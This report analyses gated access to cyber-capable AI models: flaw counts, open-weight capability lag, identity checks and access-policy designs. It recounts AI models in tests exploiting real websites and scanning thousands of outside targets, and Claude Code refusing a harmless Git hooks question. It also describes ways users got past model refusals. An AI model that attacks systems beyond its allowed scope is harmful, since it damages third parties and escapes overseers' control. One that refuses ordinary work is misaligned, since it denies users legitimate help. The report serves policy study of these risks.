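Epoch AI (2026) counted only published flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large organisations, and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI cautions that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. The 21 organisations also include companies that weren't launch partners, such as Oracle and Samsung.

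Open-source software shows more clearly what happens after a flaw is found. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software, and the table lists those figures alongside the others.

| What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found by Anthropic and its partners, mostly unpublished | Over 10,000 | To 22 May |
| Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations | About 2,500 | July |
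| Extra flaws of any severity published by 13 Glasswing firms, compared with Chinese firms | About 470 a month | April to September |
| Possible open-source flaws of any severity | 37,966 | To 2 November |
| Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | To 2 November |
| Open-source flaws patched | 629 | To 2 November |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible open-source flaws and confirmed 94% of those. However, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

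The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 on 22 May to almost 4,500 less than six months later. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quoted the figures for May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic may miss some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, but probably not enough to change the trend.

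Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records about five months after Glasswing launched. Anthropic's summary claimed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Claude also seemed to overrate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic had already found something similar. Of 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

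### Maintainers and independent researchers

Early access for large companies creates unrequested work for open-source maintainers, some of whom told Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. In an earlier search of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, if an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each. A company can budget for that, but many open-source maintainers do this work unpaid in the evenings and at weekends.

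Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, and in August it set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to find the time to review it.

Many independent researchers earn money from bug bounties, and some of the companies that pay those bounties can now find more flaws themselves. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, relative to their earlier output. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were as likely as before to report something in any given month.

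The 57% decline applies only to these specialists. Reports to the Glasswing firms from outsiders as a whole rose because so many newcomers joined in. The specialists' decline is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years per researcher, for the 981 who had done most of their work on that code. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Other companies' customers probably benefited from the researchers' move. The researchers themselves may have earned less, since a flaw in a small company's product may pay much less than one in an iPhone, but Mosk has no data on their income.

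### Blocked requests and slow approvals

The clearest example of a wrongly blocked request comes from Helton (2026), *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April, Helton asked Claude Code a harmless question about new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when, for example, a programmer saves a version of their code. Claude Code refused and told him the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program and got approval a few days later. He then asked for ransomware, which Anthropic forbids even for approved users, and Claude Code wrote it.

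That is only one person's experience, and Anthropic has changed its models and its programme since then. But the company expected some errors of the first kind. When it released Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to a weaker model. The security company Luta Security complained that the stricter safeguards Anthropic added after the June export order made defenders "move slower than the other team".

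Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often its classifiers block honest security work. Even a low error rate matters for a coding agent, because one task can involve hundreds of requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, and each request has the same independent chance. A task with 300 requests then has a 26% chance of at least one interruption:

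1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

A programmer can often reword a blocked request and continue, but an interruption is more serious for someone trying to get an attacker out of a hospital's network.

Approval takes time too. Before Anthropic had a formal programme for Mythos, organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios. Approval for Anthropic's middle tier still takes more than two weeks. Mosk found that, of the flaws in Glasswing firms' products that attackers exploited, 57% were already in use when the vendor published them. A security team that applies only after reading about such a flaw will get its answer long after the attacks have begun, so the delay least harms organisations that apply before they need the model.

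### Passports and stored prompts

Vetted users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally stores their prompts. A security tester's prompts might include an unpatched flaw in a bank's website or a map of a client's network. Anyone who stole them would have a list of weak targets that professionals had already checked. A testing firm may also have promised its clients not to share such details, and would then have to renegotiate the contract or do the job without the model.

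Zero data retention removes most of this risk, so a large company with an exemption can protect its secrets better than an independent researcher who has to accept default retention.

The ID check itself has drawbacks. Many security researchers work under online names, and Mosk had to merge 814 identities into 712 people because the same researcher often appeared under more than one name. A researcher who reports flaws in surveillance software used by her own government may have good reason not to give a company her passport. Stolen identity records are also useful to criminals. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes how fraudsters use forged documents and AI-generated faces to get past identity checks at African mobile-money services. A leaked passport scan with a matching selfie would make that easier.

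### Who is left outside

Individual researchers get the weakest access, although they find many of the flaws. In Mosk's data, researchers with no listed employer found about 53% of all vulnerabilities published since January 2024, while vendors' own teams found 4%. The finder of another 27% is unknown. Many of the individuals' finds are in small web applications, so the 53% overstates their importance. Individuals can't apply for the tiers that allow exploit development on Anthropic's models. Anthropic also excludes its free plan from the programme, which shuts out students and volunteers who can't pay.

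For small firms, the price can matter as much as the rules. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once the initial credits ran out. That was five times its price for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model the public could use when Anthropic announced Glasswing. A firm with six employees probably can't afford to search its code a thousand times at that price, though a bank can.

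Public agencies have had uneven access. In April, according to Tech Brew, a Discord group was using Mythos Preview before CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks. By June, governments were among the more than 200 organisations with access, according to Axios. A town council is worse placed than a national agency because it may have nobody who could use the model well or check its findings.

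The gates may shut out whole regions. Gorsky points out that no African government, network operator or university is among the known members of Glasswing. He can't be certain that none has access, because Anthropic didn't name most of the organisations it added. Africa has 18% of the world's population but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, so it can't soon build or run a comparable model. It is also short of people who could use one. In 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985, so access alone would help Nigeria less than the United States.

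African users still benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw, if they install the update. They benefit much less when their equipment comes from a company that Anthropic bars. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. In Mosk's data, Huawei disclosed about 19 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 12 a month from June to September, while Google's disclosures rose from 70 to 671. Huawei may have fixed other flaws without publishing them, but it had to look for them with weaker models.

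### The charge that companies pick winners

Anthropic's first choices favoured some competitors over others. The named launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not Fortinet or Check Point, and JPMorganChase but no other large bank. Some rivals may have been among the roughly 40 unnamed organisations that also got access. It isn't clear whether the named firms won any customers as a result, but a buyer choosing between two security products might well prefer the company with access to the stronger model.

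*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but raises three concerns about how companies and governments have arranged it. The first is that each AI company sets its own tiers, and some security researchers didn't understand what kind of access they had received. RUSI asks who sets the criteria, whether they are public, and what a rejected applicant can do. Anthropic has since partly answered these questions by publishing detailed requirements, but applicants it rejects can only reapply to Anthropic.

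The second concern is exclusion. RUSI argues that the June export order will push other countries to build their own models or rely on ones they can download. Mosk's results make this concern more serious because they suggest that a country's access to these models affects how many flaws its companies find and fix.

RUSI's third concern is capture, meaning that governments can shape what AI companies offer and to whom. Being a trusted partner of the US government can help a company win contracts, which gives it a reason to agree to requests it could legally refuse. Without a common standard, each company also has to negotiate alone. Capture is a different danger from a company favouring its friends, and giving the government more control over approvals could make capture worse.

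Anthropic replies that unrestricted release would have been more dangerous than unequal access. Mythos Preview had turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), and Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. If only a few organisations could have it safely, it made sense to start with those whose software protects the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people at risk is a good reason to choose Microsoft before a small software firm, but it doesn't explain a choice between two similar banks.

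Anthropic also argued that the restriction was temporary. The partners it added in June came from more than 15 countries and included water, power and healthcare providers. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. Many more organisations and individuals have been able to apply since October, so the first partners' exclusive advantage over other American firms lasted only months. Chinese-owned companies are still excluded, so an African phone company may now be able to apply for Mythos, but Huawei can't use it to fix the equipment that the phone company depends on.

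## Do open-weight models make the gates pointless?

Anthropic won't let Huawei use Mythos, but Huawei or a ransomware gang can download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is also good at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own or rented computers, and alter it. Its developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), can't stop someone who already has a copy from using it. Gates on Claude and GPT therefore restrict access to an ability only until an open-weight model matches it. This delay is called the capability lag, and most estimates from 2026 put it at four to seven months for hacking.

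### How testers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find an older closed model with the same score and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 using 70 short security tasks, with five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of just over four months. On AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months.

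AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. The choice of test can matter a lot. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best hacking models.

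Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 32% to 24%, and got further on the network, reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11. But it didn't produce a full exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading US models averaged 20.

The two institutes didn't express these results as a lag in months, and the estimate depends on which result one uses. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to Opus 4.6's 16, which implies a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On full exploits, it hadn't yet caught up with the leading models.

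CAISI also combines many tests into one rating by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. Kimi K3's rating is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

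Epoch AI built a similar index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of task they could complete, the measure behind AISI's growth estimates. It put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. The length of task that the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

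### Why the lag differs on general benchmarks

Open-weight models seem to be closer to the best closed models in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also gives a gap of four months.

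But the difference isn't consistent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the opposite, that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but only matched the older GPT-5.2 overall.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on the simulated network | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 |
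| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 on all abilities | 6 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models on the length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Open models on a general index | 4 |

Timing probably explains some of the difference between Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag and its estimate for hacking. The general estimate mostly covers the months before Mythos Preview appeared in April, while the hacking estimate comes from after it. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared. After a jump like that, the lag grows until an open-weight model makes the same jump, even if open models keep improving at their usual pace.

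The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. If every model gets nearly full marks on an old test, the models look equal. Luck can also exaggerate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score often got lucky. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get a lucky result.

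A different explanation is that Chinese developers can copy general skills from American models more easily than hacking skills, because the American models refuse to demonstrate hacking.

### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

All these estimates measure how long ago the open models' current abilities first appeared, but someone deciding whether to gate a new model needs to know how long its abilities will stay rare. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

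Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, concluded that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, an open model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

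GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own comparison of the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. But it scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, against 247 for Mythos 5.

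The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks that require many dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by up to eight months on long attacks.

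Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original makes a planted change much easier to notice, but it wouldn't help with a natural flaw, which was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison.

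### What open-weight models already do

Open models are cheaper to run than the closed models they match. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though most of those attempts would probably stop much earlier in the attack. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

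Open-weight models also rarely refuse. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same test. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Those techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI and SaferAI found a similar weakness in earlier open models.

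The most worrying demonstration so far is an experiment Epoch AI ran in October. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before most users receive it, so an attacker who understands the fix can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without expert help. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information public at the time. A person who merely visited a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours.

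The $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 per version, and a newcomer would face some of the same costs. But an attacker who had paid them once could keep attacking new versions for $1,000 each. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

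Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. That result isn't directly comparable to Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted whole releases. Still, by October, a model that anyone could download was able to do the kind of work Anthropic had used to illustrate the danger of its restricted model.

### The case for giving up on gates

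In June, Uren argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". He wrote that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best model and that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. He concluded that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on securing computer systems instead of restricting models.

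Closed models don't always stop criminals either. Uren describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded his request and stressed that he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer.

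However, an identity check might have stopped this hacker. He was careless enough to edit his CV, with his full name on it, on the same hijacked server he used for his attacks. Someone that careless might have given a company his real passport, or been put off by the request. An open model would have given him another option, but only if he knew about it and could get it working.

Open models may weaken the gates, but they also make them less harmful to honest people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and a researcher without a passport, or a company that Anthropic bars, can do the same. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

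### Do attackers need the best model, or a hosted one?

Gates still matter if some attacks need a better model than anyone can download. Epoch AI's team spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3, and failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a newer open model might succeed, and they name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to release in November. But at least for a while, attackers targeting Chrome had a good reason to look for a closed model.

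Many criminals don't need to attack well-defended targets. AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had initial access. The people who most need the best model are often spies and well-funded criminal groups, who are also the most likely to get past a gate with a front company or a stolen account. This makes the gates less useful than the difference in scores suggests.

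The difficulty of running a large open-weight model is a weaker barrier than it seems, because an attacker can rent the full GLM-5.3 from a hosting company and use it much like Claude. Ament and colleagues did this and met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai, although they described the work as a security exercise. The smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at half a byte each, they fill 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card has. But a programmer argues on the blog jyn.dev that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night.

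Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Yet Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That is mildly reassuring, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and when someone runs an open model privately, no developer has records that could reveal it.

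### How much access does a delay prevent?

A simple model shows what a gate can achieve before open models catch up. Suppose 100 attackers want a new ability, 20% of them get past the gate, and an open-weight model offers the same ability after six months. Without the gate, the attackers would have 600 attacker-months of access in that time. The gate prevents:

100 attackers × 80% stopped × 6 months = 480 attacker-months

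The table varies the lag and the share of attackers who evade the gate.

| Lag | 10% evade | 20% evade | 50% evade | 80% evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 45 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 months | 270 | 240 | 150 | 60 |
| 4 months | 360 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| 6 months | 540 | 480 | 300 | 120 |
| 10 months | 900 | 800 | 500 | 200 |

If the lag halves from six months to three, the gate prevents 240 fewer attacker-months. The reduction would be the same if the lag stayed at six months but evasion rose from 20% to 60%. An AI company can reduce evasion, but it has much less control over when a rival in Beijing releases a model.

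The top row roughly matches Z.ai's gate. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Even a perfect gate that lasted half a month could prevent only 50 attacker-months.

The model overstates the gate's benefit by treating all attackers as equally dangerous. If the 20 who evade it are skilled groups that each do five times as much damage per month as one of the other 80, the gate still prevents 80% of the attacker-months but only 44% of the damage (80 of every 180 units). The model also assumes that stopped attackers do no harm, but many would still do some with a weaker AI model.

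Delaying attackers' access to a model is most useful if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access fix 50 a month. If attackers get an equal model six months later, 700 flaws will remain, compared with 850 if they get it after three months. If defenders fixed only 10 a month, 940 would remain after six months, so fixing flaws faster would help much more than extending the delay.

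The results so far are mixed. The jyn.dev post credits Project Glasswing and Daybreak with doing "a lot of good" before open models gained the same ability. But by November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them. The Firefox experiment also shows that a published fix can help attackers until users install it.

When an open model catches up with one closed model, the companies have usually released a better one, and the gate can protect that instead. With a constant six-month lag, most attackers would always be using six-month-old abilities. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, vetted defenders would have models that can complete hacking tasks 2.4 times as long:

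2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

With a three-month lag, the advantage would be only about 1.6 times. Defenders would still have to use that advantage to make repairs, and the open models would keep getting better at attacking whatever they hadn't repaired.

### Does copying shorten the lag?

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, might explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's best answers to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that US export rules control, which would help it catch up faster too.

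The timing suggests that copying from Fable 5 can explain only part of Kimi K3's ability. Customers could use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access through normal channels. That may be long enough for a final round of training, but not for building a model from scratch. Moonshot could also have copied older Claude models over a longer period, and Anthropic had accused it of doing so in February.

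The Decoder suggests that training on Claude's answers may also explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits. A model trained on them would learn to program well without learning to attack. This explanation doesn't fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Nobody outside the companies that developed these models knows what was in the training data.

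GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can build a model that is good at hacking without copying exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. This training works well when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is often possible with hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, and about two months after its release Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two tests may have used different settings, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously. Copying may still have helped indirectly by improving the model's programming, because a model that already programs well gets more out of practice.

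Some gates slow copying more than others. Account checks haven't stopped it, since Anthropic kept finding thousands of fraudulent accounts even after it strengthened verification. Classifiers do better at keeping exploits out of the copied answers, but they can't remove general programming skill without ruining the product. Restricting the strongest model to vetted teams should be the most effective, because copying takes so many requests. A team at Anthropic's limit of 75 users would need about 8,500 exchanges per person per day to match the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in June. That is roughly ten times the average per account at the campaign's later peak, and Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing.

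If such limits delayed the next open model by one month, the gate in the example would prevent 80 attacker-months on top of the original 480. But the limits would do little to delay a developer that, like Z.ai, can teach its model to hack by having it practice.

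## How could the gates be designed better?

Researchers proposed rules for sorting the users of powerful models well before Anthropic and OpenAI opened their security programmes. Both companies now do much of what those early proposals recommended. But they still make nearly all the decisions themselves, and an applicant they refuse can usually do little except reapply.

### Four published designs

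Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, complained that companies decided who got which kind of access case by case, with little evidence or explanation. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define a trusted party. The paper proposed that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy" built around a grid. The rows would be groups of users, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, and the columns would be ways to use a model, from a chat window to downloading the weights. The company would fill in each cell after testing what that group could do with that kind of access, and would commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing it.

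A second design, published in 2025 under the name "differential access", aims to give defenders an advantage as well as to keep attackers out. The developer scores a model's hacking skill in several areas from 0 to 6 and uses the highest score. The scale is based on AISI's, where 4 is the level of a human expert and 6 that of a well-resourced state. The developer promotes access to weak models, manages access to stronger ones, and denies the strongest to all but a few defenders, chosen by how securely they could use the model and how many people depend on them. A water company might serve many people but be poorly equipped to use the model securely, so it may be better off with a security vendor's product than with the model itself.

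*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), considers a different group, the outside evaluators who test closed models. Its matrix sets each kind of access against risks such as model theft and stolen credentials, and rates most combinations low, medium or high. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not on measured losses. Connecting a model to outside tools, which is relevant to coding agents, rates high for "access persistence" because an attacker who hides a backdoor in a tool could keep getting in after the approval ends.

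The newest design is the most ambitious. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier. Anyone may use the first anonymously, while only vetted organisations may use the third. A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score decides:

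tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

This rule works poorly for coding agents because a low score in one column never offsets a high score in another. An agent that works for hours and runs its own commands is near the top of Toh and Jain's autonomy scale, which pushes it towards Tier 3 even if its hacking skill is modest. A student's programming assistant could therefore end up in the tier for vetted organisations.

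| | Responsible Access Policies | Differential access | Evaluator access | MAIAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | A plan to give a group a new kind of access | The model's highest hacking score | A request to test a closed model | The system's tier |
| Who faces the check | Groups of users | Defenders, sometimes down to individual staff | Testing organisations and their staff | Users of the upper two tiers |
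| Who decides | The developer, under published rules | The developer, or a third party it appoints | The developer, under a contract | An independent body sets the tiers and conditions |
| What the decider monitors | How a group uses a closely watched trial version | Volume and sign-ins, plus prompts and answers on riskier models | Sessions, patterns of queries, dormant accounts | Recorded use, with full logs in the top tier |

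None of the four seems to give refused applicants a right to appeal. Kembery and Reed come closest, since they want companies to publish the rules so that outsiders can contest them.

### What the labs have adopted

The labs' programmes most resemble differential access. One model scheme for differential access blocks exploit requests from most users but allows them from vetted researchers, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. Another gathers a small group of major software and security firms, much like Project Glasswing. A third gives defenders a dangerous model's results without giving them access to the model, which is roughly how Claude Security works. The labs may have reached the same ideas independently.

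Differential access suggests making approved users revalidate regularly, or ending their access when the agreed job is done. Neither lab's published rules give approvals an expiry date.

Anthropic's October rules list the evidence for each tier, which brings the company much closer to the published procedure that Kembery and Reed asked for. OpenAI still describes its criteria in general terms. Neither company has made the advance commitments about withdrawing access, so a hospital that builds its emergency plans around Mythos can't know how serious a violation would have to be for it to lose the model.

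Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware keys and credentials that expire automatically, and the labs require versions of both. Anthropic goes further in its Console, where organisations must turn off API keys for the two higher tiers. Hurel and colleagues also wanted a common vocabulary, but the labs don't yet share one. OpenAI's "Blue" and Anthropic's "Defense Access" sound equivalent but cover different models and work.

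MAIAM is dated September 2026, weeks before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, so it probably didn't influence them. Its main demand is for an independent body to set the tiers, and no such body exists yet.

### Verify everyone, or only those who ask for more?

The best reason to verify every user is that an attacker doesn't have to ask for special access. The hacker Uren described broke into at least 14 companies with ordinary models by rewording his requests. The North Korean workers who used Claude to keep their fraudulent jobs mostly wanted normal programming help, so they would never have faced a check on dual-use requests. Verifying every user would also make bans much harder to escape.

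Verifying every user would shut out many more honest people than verifying only those who want dual-use abilities. Suppose a service has 10 million users and its check wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. Universal verification would lock about 100,000 of them out of the product. If only the 100,000 users who want dual-use abilities have to verify, the check would wrongly reject about 1,000, who could still use the ordinary model. Universal verification would also put a hundred times as many users' identity documents at risk of theft.

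A company can also wait to verify a user's identity until it has a reason to. Anthropic already asks some users for ID as part of "routine platform integrity checks", though it doesn't explain what prompts these checks. A clearer rule might be to verify any account after five flagged requests. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged Uren's hacker nine times and GPT-5.2 flagged him once, so under this rule only Anthropic would have asked him for ID. If the limit were one flag, both companies would have checked him, but they would also have checked people like Helton, who asked Claude Code a harmless question about Git hooks and was refused.

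Verifying users only when they request dual-use access or their accounts look suspicious seems better than verifying everyone, as long as the public models refuse to help with most advanced attacks. If jailbreaks became easy and reliable, restricting dual-use access would offer little protection, and the case for verifying everyone would be much stronger.

### Approve the person or the target?

Both labs approve people and organisations, then rely on those users' promises about targets. OpenAI ties approval to a particular organisation, workspace or project, but neither company appears to ask for technical proof that the tester controls the target.

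Proving control of a website is already routine elsewhere on the internet. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate for a website, it gives the applicant a random code and checks that the code appears on the site or in its domain records, where only someone who controls the site or the records can put it. An AI company could check its customers the same way, then have the agent's harness block traffic to any address that hasn't passed the check. Anthropic already makes cloud customers run a command to prove that they administer their account, but uses the proof only to link the account to an approval.

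The most convincing evidence for checking the target comes from tests run by people whom any vetting process would have approved. In an exercise OpenAI described, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A misconfiguration let the test environment reach the internet, and the model exploited the real website, then found and used credentials for it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an Anthropic research model that couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, should have stopped both intrusions.

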